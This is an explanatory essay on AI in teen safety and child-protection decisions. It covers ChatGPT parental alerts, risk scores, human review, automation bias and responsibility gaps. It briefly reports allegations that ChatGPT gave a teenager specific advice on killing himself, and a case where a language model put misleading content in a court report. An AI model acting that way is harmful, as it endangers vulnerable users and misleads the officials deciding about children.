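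Adam Raine, a teenager from Southern California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, blaming its "deliberate design choices" and citing many exchanges in which they say ChatGPT gave him specific advice on killing himself, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. In early September, OpenAI announced that it would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and would notify them if their teenagers showed signs of acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that Character.AI, a rival that people have also blamed for more than one teenager's suicide, had introduced similar parental controls that March.

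OpenAI's alerts to parents started on 29 September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company said it would sometimes raise a false alarm but preferred this to staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

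OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In a July 2026 update to the announcement, it said it would also tell parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity. In August it added alerts about eating disorders when it launched a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules. Trained reviewers decide on every alert about self-harm or disordered eating, though the process may differ when OpenAI closes an account over violence. The parent receives a short description of the concern but no part of the conversation. The teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can unlink them at any time. If the teenager does unlink them, OpenAI tells the parent and the alerts stop.

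So a person decides whether to tell Maya's mother, but only if the software flags Maya's messages. Reviewers can stop a false alarm but can't act on a crisis that the software misses.

### Whether parents can rely on the alerts

Neither the launch announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. A parent would need to know what share of real crises lead to an alert and what share of alerts are false. OpenAI says only that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

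The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on media. Its testers posed as teenagers and ran the same prompts before and after the August launch, more than 4,000 in all. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

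Testers received two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). One alert could properly cover a long conversation, so this does not mean that the system missed 448 crises. The result for new accounts is more informative, because none of the 13 produced an alert. If the system alerted parents for one in five such accounts, the chance of no alerts from 13 would be 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%, so the true rate for these accounts is probably lower than one in five.

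OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Its help page warns that alerts may take a few hours to start working after a parent and teenager link accounts, so a test run immediately after linking would find none. Real teenagers may also write differently from testers, and the test could not measure false alarms because no real teenagers who were safe used the test accounts. Still, it is hard to dismiss the group as an opponent of the product. The institute takes money from some of the companies it assesses, though it says it has full control over its results, and in 2025 a Common Sense Media director had called the parental controls "a good starting point".

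If alerts do depend on a long history, the worst case for a parent is a child who has just opened an account and is already in crisis. The institute also found that test accounts registered as adult accounts never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be thirteen. A child who lies about her age at sign-up may therefore get none of these protections.

The alerts do not yet meet the conditions for justified reliance. OpenAI has given parents no track record to judge, and most of what they know about how the system fails comes from an outside group. If the system misses a crisis, it sends no message, so neither Maya nor her mother would know there was an error to correct. OpenAI gains from teenagers using ChatGPT and could lose them if it alerted parents too often, but each lawsuit over a death gives it a reason to alert more. When the teenage version came out, child-safety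 experts similarly told Engadget that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products get the benefit of the doubt (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints from eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits that week, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

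A mother who receives an alert should still take it seriously, since a trained person has looked at the conversation and seen cause for concern. But she cannot treat the absence of an alert as a sign that her daughter is well.

### What a counsellor would do

Human counsellors face Maya's request regularly and have rules for it. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics (2014) requires confidentiality except when disclosure is needed to protect the client or someone else from serious and foreseeable harm. Where possible, the counsellor tells the client first, involves her in the decision and reveals only what is essential. US state laws also generally require counsellors to report suspected child abuse to the authorities.

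OpenAI comes closer to this for adults than for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate someone for the company to notify in a crisis. ChatGPT warns the user that the company may contact this person and suggests ways for her to start the conversation herself. Reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, and usually aim to do so within an hour.

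| | Linked teenager | Adult with a Trusted Contact | Counsellor's client under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | The linked parent or guardian | An adult the user chose | Usually a parent; the authorities if the counsellor suspects abuse |
| Warning beforehand | None mentioned in the published rules | Yes | Where possible |
| Who decides | OpenAI's reviewers, for self-harm | OpenAI's reviewers | The counsellor |
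| What they hear | The type of concern | The general reason | Only what is essential |

If Maya gets no warning before her mother walks in at one in the morning, phone in hand, she may conclude that she can't confide in anyone. A counsellor who said, "I have to tell your mum, so let's work out how," would also be breaking a confidence, but Maya would have some say in how it happened. OpenAI could add a similar message for teenagers. But a chatbot can't stay in the room while a teenager takes in the news, as a counsellor can, and the warning might lead her to unlink the account or hide what she is planning.

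The difference is greater when the parent is the danger. If Maya is hurting herself because her stepfather abuses her, a counsellor would report him to child protection. Under the rules on OpenAI's help page, the linked parent or guardian gets the alert, and the page describes no exception for a teenager who is afraid of that person. The alert leaves out the transcript, which gives her some protection, but a violent stepfather who learns that she has been talking about self-harm may guess that she also mentioned the abuse. If such cases went straight to the authorities instead, software that misread a joke or a short story could start an investigation of an innocent family.

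Counsellors have no published error rate either, and many teenagers who would never see one will message a chatbot late at night. Counsellors have the advantage chiefly because they can ask Maya questions before they decide, while OpenAI's reviewers judge her from what she has written.

### What people accept from machines

No large survey seems to have covered whether a chatbot should tell a parent about a child's secret, but some have covered similar roles. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. The sample matched the population by age, sex and politics. Each person rated 12 of the 100 uses, so only about 70 people judged each one.

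| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
| A robot that cares for children, including feeding and changing them | 1.89 |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 |
| Following advice whose reasoning is too complex for any human to understand | 3.06 |
| An AI psychologist as one's main source of mental-health support | 3.14 |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 |
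| Emotional support during a personal crisis | 4.25 |

People rated the robot carer barely higher than the machine that sentences criminals. Of those who judged it, 86% called it risky, 78% called it unnatural, and only 15% saw a benefit to anyone. People mildly favoured emotional support from AI in a crisis, but didn't favour making it the main source of help. The questions didn't specify the user's age, and people might well be less favourable if asked about a fifteen-year-old.

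Five perceived qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average ratings across the 100 uses: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22), but the survey cannot show whether experience made them more accepting or people who already liked AI used it more. If experience does raise acceptance, the ratings may rise as children grow up with chatbots, even if the chatbots don't get safer.

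People are more willing to accept a machine that only enforces a rule humans have already made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI above humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. The studies concern business ethics, and a machine without motives can still serve those of the company that built it. Some decisions about children look like rule enforcement, such as sending an investigator whenever a report alleges severe neglect. Alerting a parent whenever a teenager is in serious danger might look like that too, but somebody still has to judge whether Maya's message means that she is in danger.

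## The case for a human decision, and whether human review provides it

Many people would want a person to make the gravest decisions about a child even if a machine had the better record. The philosopher Christine Susienka argues that they would be right. Her argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who makes a life-changing decision about a person owes that person recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision.
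3. A machine cannot bear that weight.
4. So when a machine decides, the person does not get the respect they are due, even if the decision is correct.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall wrote in 1977 about recognition respect, the respect that people owe someone simply as a person. Nobody has to earn it, so a family court owes it to Sam's mother however badly she has looked after him. Susienka thinks the duty is especially strong between people already connected by a role, such as a judge and the families in her courtroom or a doctor and his patients.

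To bear the moral weight of removing Sam, a judge has to endorse the order for this particular boy, knowing what it will do to his life. Susienka says that changing someone's life "ought not leave us cold", even when the decision is right. An official who only passes on a machine's answer doesn't meet this standard. This objection applies even when nobody has made a mistake, so it isn't about blame for errors.

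Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in a thin sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she argues that machines cannot take responsibility for their decisions, because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and a body that can be hurt as a person's can. Functionalists would dispute some of this. Susienka also argues that even if a machine could take responsibility, it would not have the relationships that give people duties to one another, so people might still be wrong to let it decide.

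She also objects that a machine judges people by what happened to others like them. "Probability tells us nothing about any individual case," she writes, which is too strong. If 40 of 100 children with records like Sam's came to harm, that is a good reason to visit Sam. An experienced judge reasons from past cases too. But Sam can fairly expect someone to find out how he differs from those children.

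Another argument concerns the people who give the decision away. Susienka borrows from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that citizens need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who applies a law to one family after another has to keep asking whether it is a good law. If she has removed ten children whose parents could not find housing, she may start to press for more housing, whereas a machine trained to match her orders would just order an eleventh removal. This is plausible, although an analyst who studied the machine's orders could notice the same pattern.

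Susienka says a machine may sometimes be the best option available for such decisions, as long as people recognise what they are giving up. She would have the public debate and decide which decisions need a person.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some grave cases. Such a right could bar machines from making certain decisions, or it could let people opt out of a machine's decision or appeal against it. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as earlier advocates of the right, but they take quite different views.

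*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) criticises an approach to AI that aims to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, and proposes a "humanistic" ethics instead. On such a view, it can matter who decided about Sam and how, not only whether people got the result they wanted.

Huq is closer to a critic of the right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds every possible justification for it inadequate. He thinks people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he warns that letting people appeal to a human could increase errors. In his example, if the parents who object to their children's low school grades are mostly wealthy, and the grades were correct, fallible human reviewers may raise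 them anyway.

Some invented figures show how this could happen with removals. Suppose a machine recommends removing 100 children and is wrong about 10 of them. A judge hears appeals and gets 80% of cases right, whichever way the machine decided. If all 100 families appeal, she corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes but sends home 18 of the 90 children who needed to leave. There are now 20 wrong decisions instead of 10. If only 20 families appeal, including all 10 that the machine got wrong, she corrects 8 mistakes and adds 2, which leaves 4. In general, appeals reduce errors only if

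share of appealed decisions that were wrong > share of cases the reviewer gets wrong.

Susienka's argument does not depend on people making fewer mistakes, so this arithmetic does not refute it. It does show that the right could harm children, and the 18 sent back into danger could fairly say that nobody had respected them. Huq would instead review the machine's overall performance and improve it. That would help future families, but a mother would have nobody to tell if the database confused her with her sister.

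*A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public may come to prefer AI decisions. If the right rested only on public preference, it would then disappear. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks this result should lead us to ask why people trust one another so little, rather than simply to use more AI.

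### What a court owes a baby

Susienka describes recognition respect as something people are due "on account of being human moral agents". A three-week-old girl is not a moral agent, because she cannot take responsibility for anything or hold anyone else responsible. She also will not notice whether a judge or a program ordered her removal. The argument, read strictly, applies to her parents but not to her, although the order will change her life more than theirs.

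The best reply draws on Susienka's appeals, elsewhere in her case, to the equal worth of every human being and to the vulnerability that people share. A baby has both. Most people would think that a surgeon who mocked an unconscious patient had failed to respect him, even if the patient never found out. Similarly, a judge can treat the girl as someone whose life matters for its own sake, not just as an item in her mother's case. The judge might ask how often the girl will see her mother over the next few months, or who will hold her at night. At sixteen, the girl may ask to read her file, and a judge who writes her reasons with that reader in mind is showing respect to a person who cannot receive it yet.

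The argument survives with this reply, but it supports a different conclusion. If the girl's vulnerability calls for respect, then protecting her from injury is a large part of respecting her. She is hurt by a broken skull but not by a slight that would wound an adult. For babies, the argument gives a good reason for a person to take responsibility for the decision, but a weaker reason to accept more errors in exchange.

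### Hurried officials and frightened children

An overworked official may give a family no more recognition than a machine would. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a screening team has one hour to discuss up to four reports. If the team runs out of time, its lead supervisor decides the remaining reports alone. The team members have other main jobs and sign up for screening a few times a month, so some know the procedure much better than others.

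Susienka answers that people can do better, and that turning to machines when officials fail means giving up on those officials. This is a good answer where an agency could hire more staff, because the failure is then a reason to hire them. It is weaker where there is no money to do so, because the choice is then between a hurried person and a machine, and the family may lose little by getting the machine. The objection also shows that a human signature is not enough. Sam's mother needs the court's attention, and a machine that took over some of the paperwork might leave officials more time to give it.

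A child may also care more about being safe than about being respected. Suppose ten-year-old Leila's father hits her. She may not mind whether a person or a machine makes the decision, as long as the hitting stops. Susienka allows that some people, such as those who have suffered from biased officials, might prefer a machine, and she does not want to stop them from choosing one. But Leila cannot make that choice alone, and her baby brother cannot make it at all, so adults have to choose for them.

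If a machine missed 20 endangered children in every 1,000 reports and the best human process missed 40, an adult choosing on a child's behalf would have a strong reason to pick the machine. If the figures were 20 and 21, the adult could reasonably give more weight to respect. Susienka does not say how much extra danger would be too much, and there may be no general answer.

Agencies seldom face such a stark choice, however, since no trial has yet shown that children do better when the person is left out of the decision. Respect can also make a decision safer. An official who sits down with Leila and listens may learn something that no database would contain, such as that her father has a key to her grandmother's flat, where the agency was planning to send her.

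### Danaher on tragic choices

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether it is always good for a person to bear the weight of a decision. He starts from choices in which two duties conflict and neither cancels the other, as in Sam's case. The court owes Sam safety and schooling, and also a life with his mother if he can have one. Whatever the judge decides, she will leave one of these duties unmet, and she may regret it for years even if she chose well. Philosophers call what is left over after such a choice a moral remainder.

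According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was easy, which means hiding from the truth. They can face the choice and live with the result, but they may suffer badly, and others may blame them unfairly for a decision that had no good answer. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who suffers in their place. Facebook's content moderators, for example, suffer from viewing horrifying material so that other people don't have to see it.

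Handing the choice to a machine would avoid that harm, because present machines do not suffer. Danaher argues that this is sometimes worth doing even though it creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame for the outcome. He limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that take the conflicting values into account and that people have good reason to think reliable. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

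One objection is that officials who choose to use a machine are still responsible for what it does. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice being delegated is agonising. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may sensibly let an arbitrator do it, and neither is then responsible for where the line falls.

The comparison does not fit Sam's case well. The farmers agreed to the arbitrator, but Sam's mother has not agreed to a machine, and using one would mostly relieve the judge's burden rather than hers. Danaher also thinks it can be better for a system not to reveal how it weighed the values in a tragic choice. A court that follows the UN children's rights committee cannot accept that in Sam's case, because the committee requires officials to explain how they weighed a child's interests.

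The strongest reply to Danaher is that regret is useful to the child. A judge who is troubled by taking Sam from his mother has a reason to order frequent visits, ask how the placement is going and send him home if his mother recovers. An agency could turn some of this into rules, but somebody would still have to care whether the visits were helping Sam. These decisions do burden judges and caseworkers, but agencies can reduce that burden in other ways, such as sharing hard decisions among several people, lowering caseloads and offering counselling. These measures still leave someone who can answer Sam's questions.

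### Relying too much on the machine, or too little

Many governments hope to combine the benefits of machine and human judgement by having a machine recommend and a person review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes requiring human review as a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate such systems. Human review would meet Susienka's demand only if the reviewer really made the decision, and she doubts that reviewers often would, because of the psychological and organisational pressure to agree with the machine. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that decisions about people need moral and emotional judgement that algorithms lack, but they add that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas, raises the newer problem that the human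 reviewer might rely on a more powerful AI to do the reviewing.

Research gives some grounds for concern about how people use automated advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. A pilot may miss a fault because no warning light came on, or a doctor may order a needless test because the software suggested it. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make this bias worse, while having to account for one's decisions reduces it. Susienka cites work from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that AI advice strongly influences practitioners even when they know its limits.

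Other studies have found the opposite, called algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine make mistakes may ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found overreliance in tasks such as flying and diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the facts, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do. A hotline score is such a forecast, so research on pilots may not be a good guide to how a screener will treat it.

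Reviewers can also follow a machine selectively, which can add bias as well as remove it. In a study of Maryland judges that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, clerical errors had made some sentencing recommendations too lenient or too harsh. The judges tended to follow the mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offenders but to discount the mistakenly harsh ones. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

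### What caseworkers say about a score

The most detailed study of how child-protection staff treat a risk score comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which tested a risk tool in a separate randomised trial. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings that covered 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal. The county told them to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score.

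When the score agreed with a team's decision, the team said so and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Middling scores frustrated the staff. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who entered foster care, but the teams discussed only the score.

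A middling score indicates that a child is neither among the safest nor among the most endangered. But the teams had to decide whether to investigate, and the transcripts show no sign that they had a threshold to compare the score with. Without one, a score of 12 could not settle that decision.

When a score contradicted the team, the workers usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present situation. Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not use the new report. Others were guesses, such as the expectation that parents' criminal records would raise the score, although the tool did not use them. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training material. One team decided not to investigate possible neglect despite a score of 19, and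 a worker noted that the boy had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces".

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts possibly caused by abuse. In the other, the team had decided not to open a new investigation of alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one worker felt uncomfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Across all the reports, they found no clear link between scores and decisions, though the small sample could have missed a modest one.

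These workers did not defer to the tool, so in Susienka's terms the decisions stayed human. But the score did little to inform them. They criticized the tool only when it disagreed with them, though their criticisms applied equally when it agreed. Looking at the score last protected their independence, but by then they had already made up their minds. In the Colorado trial described earlier, a score seemed to help by changing what teams discussed, which is harder to do after the discussion is over.

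The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study them. Staff might rely on a score more as they get used to it, but the little evidence on this suggests the opposite. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score's small effects on screening faded over time.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, a software fault created an unplanned test of whether hotline staff would follow a wrong score. After the tool's launch, some database searches returned zeros instead of a family's history, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low, though the errors were often small. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have shown.

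Staff decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Reports that should have triggered the default investigation were investigated about equally often whether or not the screen showed the notice.

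Staff do not seem to have noticed the fault itself. They had the caller's account and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct history, and they apparently gave these enough weight to make up for a misleading score. A "correct" score here means only the one the tool's formula would have produced without the fault. The figures on opened cases are some evidence that the children were in more trouble than the displayed score suggested, but those figures depend on the judgement of agency staff.

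The results are less reassuring about scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly showed the notice for a default investigation, staff investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports that showed it and about 45% for reports overall. Staff therefore rejected wrong notices only slightly more often than notices in general. A later and fuller analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, under almost the same title, found only 41 reports with a wrong notice. There was a hint that the notice had led staff to investigate families who did not need it, but 41 reports were too few to be sure.

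The later paper also warns that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may have differed from other families in ways that staff could hear on the phone, which would make the staff look better at catching errors than they were. No agency could ethically give staff wrong scores on purpose to test this, so this imperfect evidence may remain the best available from live cases.

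Human discretion also affected fairness. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the county had simply followed the displayed scores, its investigation rate would have been 15 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children than for other reports. Because staff made the decisions, the gap stayed at 9 points, the same as before the county adopted the tool.

### What a real review needs

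Allegheny's staff could make up for bad scores because they had other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the staff had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records for themselves. People hired since then might not be able to do the same. An agency could preserve the skill by training new staff without scores and having all staff decide some cases without them.

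Independent information is harder to preserve when an AI system writes the file. A supervisor who doubts a risk score can open the family's records, but one who reads only a language model's summary of a home visit has nothing to compare it with. If the summary leaves out a bruise, even a careful review will not reveal it. To catch the omission, she would need the recording or the visiting social worker's own notes, as would any second AI system that checked the summary for her.

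She would also need time to use them. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including less than three minutes of discussion before they looked at the score. That may be enough for a plainly trivial report, but not for one that follows 29 earlier ones. If an agency introduces a machine to cut staff, the remaining staff lose the time they need to disagree with it. Explaining the machine's advice in more detail does not necessarily help, because some studies have found that explanations make people rely on the machine too much. Asking people to decide before they see the advice has also had mixed results in experiments.

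Reviewers need the authority to disagree in both directions. Allegheny's supervisors have to explain their decision in writing only when they reject a default investigation. The county could ask for a sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject it. This would also give the family a record that somebody had thought about them, which is closer than a signature to what Susienka asks for.

Staff must not be penalized for disagreeing with the score. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score. If a child dies after a worker overrides a high score, that score will be in the file, so a worker who expects to be made the scapegoat has a strong reason to follow the score. An agency can reduce that fear by judging decisions on what the worker knew at the time, and by checking a random sample of cases in which staff followed the score as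 well as cases in which they overrode it.

An agency cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether its human review works. Staff who never override the machine may have an accurate one or may not be reading the files, and staff who often override it may be doing so in the wrong cases. A better test would be to give reviewers files from closed cases whose history is known, with some scores deliberately altered, and see whether they reject the altered scores more often than the unaltered ones. This would put no child at risk. If the reviewers did no better than chance, the agency would know that they were not protecting children from the machine's mistakes.

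## Who is responsible when a child is harmed

Suppose a hotline screens out a report about a two-year-old boy after a model gives his family a low risk score. A supervisor glances at the file and agrees. A month later the boy is in hospital with a fractured skull, and his grandmother wants to know who is responsible. She may want someone to blame, someone to pay for his care, or someone to tell her what happened. These could be different people, and there may be nobody to blame.

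### Blame, liability and the duty to give an account

Blaming someone means holding that she did wrong and that it is fitting to resent her or expect an apology. Liability is a legal obligation on a person or organisation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A duty to give an account obliges someone to explain what happened and answer questions about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect such an account when something goes wrong, and the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible.

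A manufacturer can be liable for a cot that collapses even if it took every reasonable precaution, because many countries make producers pay for defects without proof of fault. An agency can deserve blame without being liable. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him into a coma in Wisconsin in 1984. County social workers had repeatedly recorded signs of abuse and left him at home, but in 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not make the county liable. Someone can also owe an explanation without being liable or to blame. If a director joins an agency a week after it fails a child, she is not responsible for the failure, but the child's grandmother can still expect her to explain what went wrong.

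An argument that nobody is to blame for a machine's error therefore doesn't settle who should pay or explain. The argument could still matter a great deal to the grandmother, who may care less about money than about hearing someone admit they did wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary machines. The maker explains in the instructions what the user should expect, and so passes control to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

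Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. The parents only switched it on, and the maker never programmed it to gallop. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
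2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour after it leaves the factory.
3. So neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control what it does.
4. So when it causes harm, there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible.

Robert Sparrow, who also argues that machines cannot be moral, applied similar reasoning to war in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers could not foresee every choice it would make, and may have warned the army about this. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently of their commanders but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

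Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so it will have to face the responsibility gap.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Legislators can make a company pay for harm it could not foresee, as with the cot. His argument is stronger when applied to blame, since it seems unfair to resent someone for something they could neither know about nor prevent.

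How well it fits child protection depends on the system. A predictive risk model such as Allegheny's keeps the same formula until someone updates it, and its designers can work out the score it will give any family. A language model is more like the robot pet, even if it doesn't learn from each conversation. Nobody wrote a rule for it to list a sinister doll among the parents' strengths, and its developer could not have predicted that sentence.

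### Whether choosing to use the machine is enough

In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that nobody has control, arguing that a commander can control what an autonomous weapon does without choosing each of its steps. Roughly, she has control over a harm if it would happen in a range of similar circumstances when she gives the order, and would not happen if she held back. Similarly, a director who lets a machine screen reports has some control over which children it passes over, because she could have left the decision to her staff.

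She also knows more than Matthias suggests in the third step of his argument. In the earlier invented example, a county that used the higher threshold would miss 25 of 50 endangered children. It could not know which 25, but a driver who speeds past a school does not know which child she will hit either, and few people would accept that as an excuse.

The comparison with the driver has a limit, because she could slow down, whereas every way of screening reports will miss some children. If the county compared the alternatives honestly and chose the safest one it could afford, it may have done nothing wrong, and in that case nobody in the agency is to blame for the boy's fractured skull. But harm without blame existed long before learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view,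 and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame for the loss, and society bears the cost.

Learning machines add to this old problem because there may be no one to blame for their mistakes. If a screener ignored a caller who said that a boy's father had thrown him against a wall, the boy's grandmother could blame the screener. If a language model took the call and missed the same sentence, she could blame only the people who bought or built it, and they may have acted reasonably. What the family would rightly have called a wrong is then more like bad luck. This gap in responsibility is widest when the machine acts alone and much narrower when a person has read the file and could have disagreed.

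Matthias considers having an expert check the output of software that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the designers meant the software for places without experts. Child-protection agencies do have experts, so those that remove them from the decision create a gap in responsibility that they could have avoided.

### Sharing responsibility and assigning it in advance

Daniel Tigard goes further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms. A person's act can reflect badly on her character, she can owe others her reasons for it, or she can be open to sanctions. If one form does not fit a case, another may. On this view, the boy's grandmother can demand the director's reasons for using the tool even if it would be unfair to resent the director. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nobody is responsible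 when nobody can fairly be blamed, but it doesn't give the grandmother someone to blame, if that is what she wants.

An agency can also assign responsibilities before it starts using a tool. It could write down who keeps the records up to date, who chooses the threshold, who reviews each case, and who speaks to the family after an error. Each of these people would understand and control one part of the system. The records manager could not then say she had assumed the reviewer would spot an out-of-date address.

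Appointing a responsible person works well for deciding who is liable and who must explain what happened, but an agency cannot make someone blameworthy by appointing her. If she has neither the budget nor the authority to correct the records, she is only a scapegoat.

Others suspect that the gap mainly serves as an excuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996) that people use computers as scapegoats. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) coined the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's responsibility by inserting technology into a decision. An official who tells the grandmother that "the system scored him low" may be telling the truth, but she leaves out that her own agency chose the system and the threshold. Families can spend years trying to get past such answers, as thousands of Dutch parents did in the benefits scandal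 covered in the next section.

Institutions find the gap argument convenient, but that doesn't make it false. Still, before accepting that nobody was in control, an inquiry should at least ask who bought the tool, who set its threshold and who decided how many staff would check it.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that runs it.

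One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments, and they stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion did not look beyond them. Elish also asks how years of watching a machine fly had affected the pilots' skills, and why the system returned control to them at such a bad moment.

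A child-protection supervisor who approves a machine's recommendations is in a similar position. If she has an hour for four reports and sees only a summary, she cannot really check the recommendations, but her name will be on the record. Her review then does little to protect the child, and the agency can blame her if the child is harmed.

The Victorian worker who used ChatGPT for a court report only partly fits Elish's description. The worker could have corrected the passage about the doll, so some blame was fair. But a manager had approved it, and the privacy regulator was right to fault the department as well.

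An inquiry can often tell whether a reviewer is at fault or is taking the blame for others by asking what she would have had to do to catch the error. She bears some of the blame if she only had to read the page in front of her. If she would have needed records she could not open or time she was not given, the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

### The girl in Mie Prefecture

The Japan Times reported in 2023 that officials in Mie Prefecture, Japan, had relied on an AI assessment when they chose to leave a four-year-old girl at home in the city of Tsu, and that she had since died. Press reports put the assessment at 39%. Her death appeared to be a clear result of officials trusting a machine.

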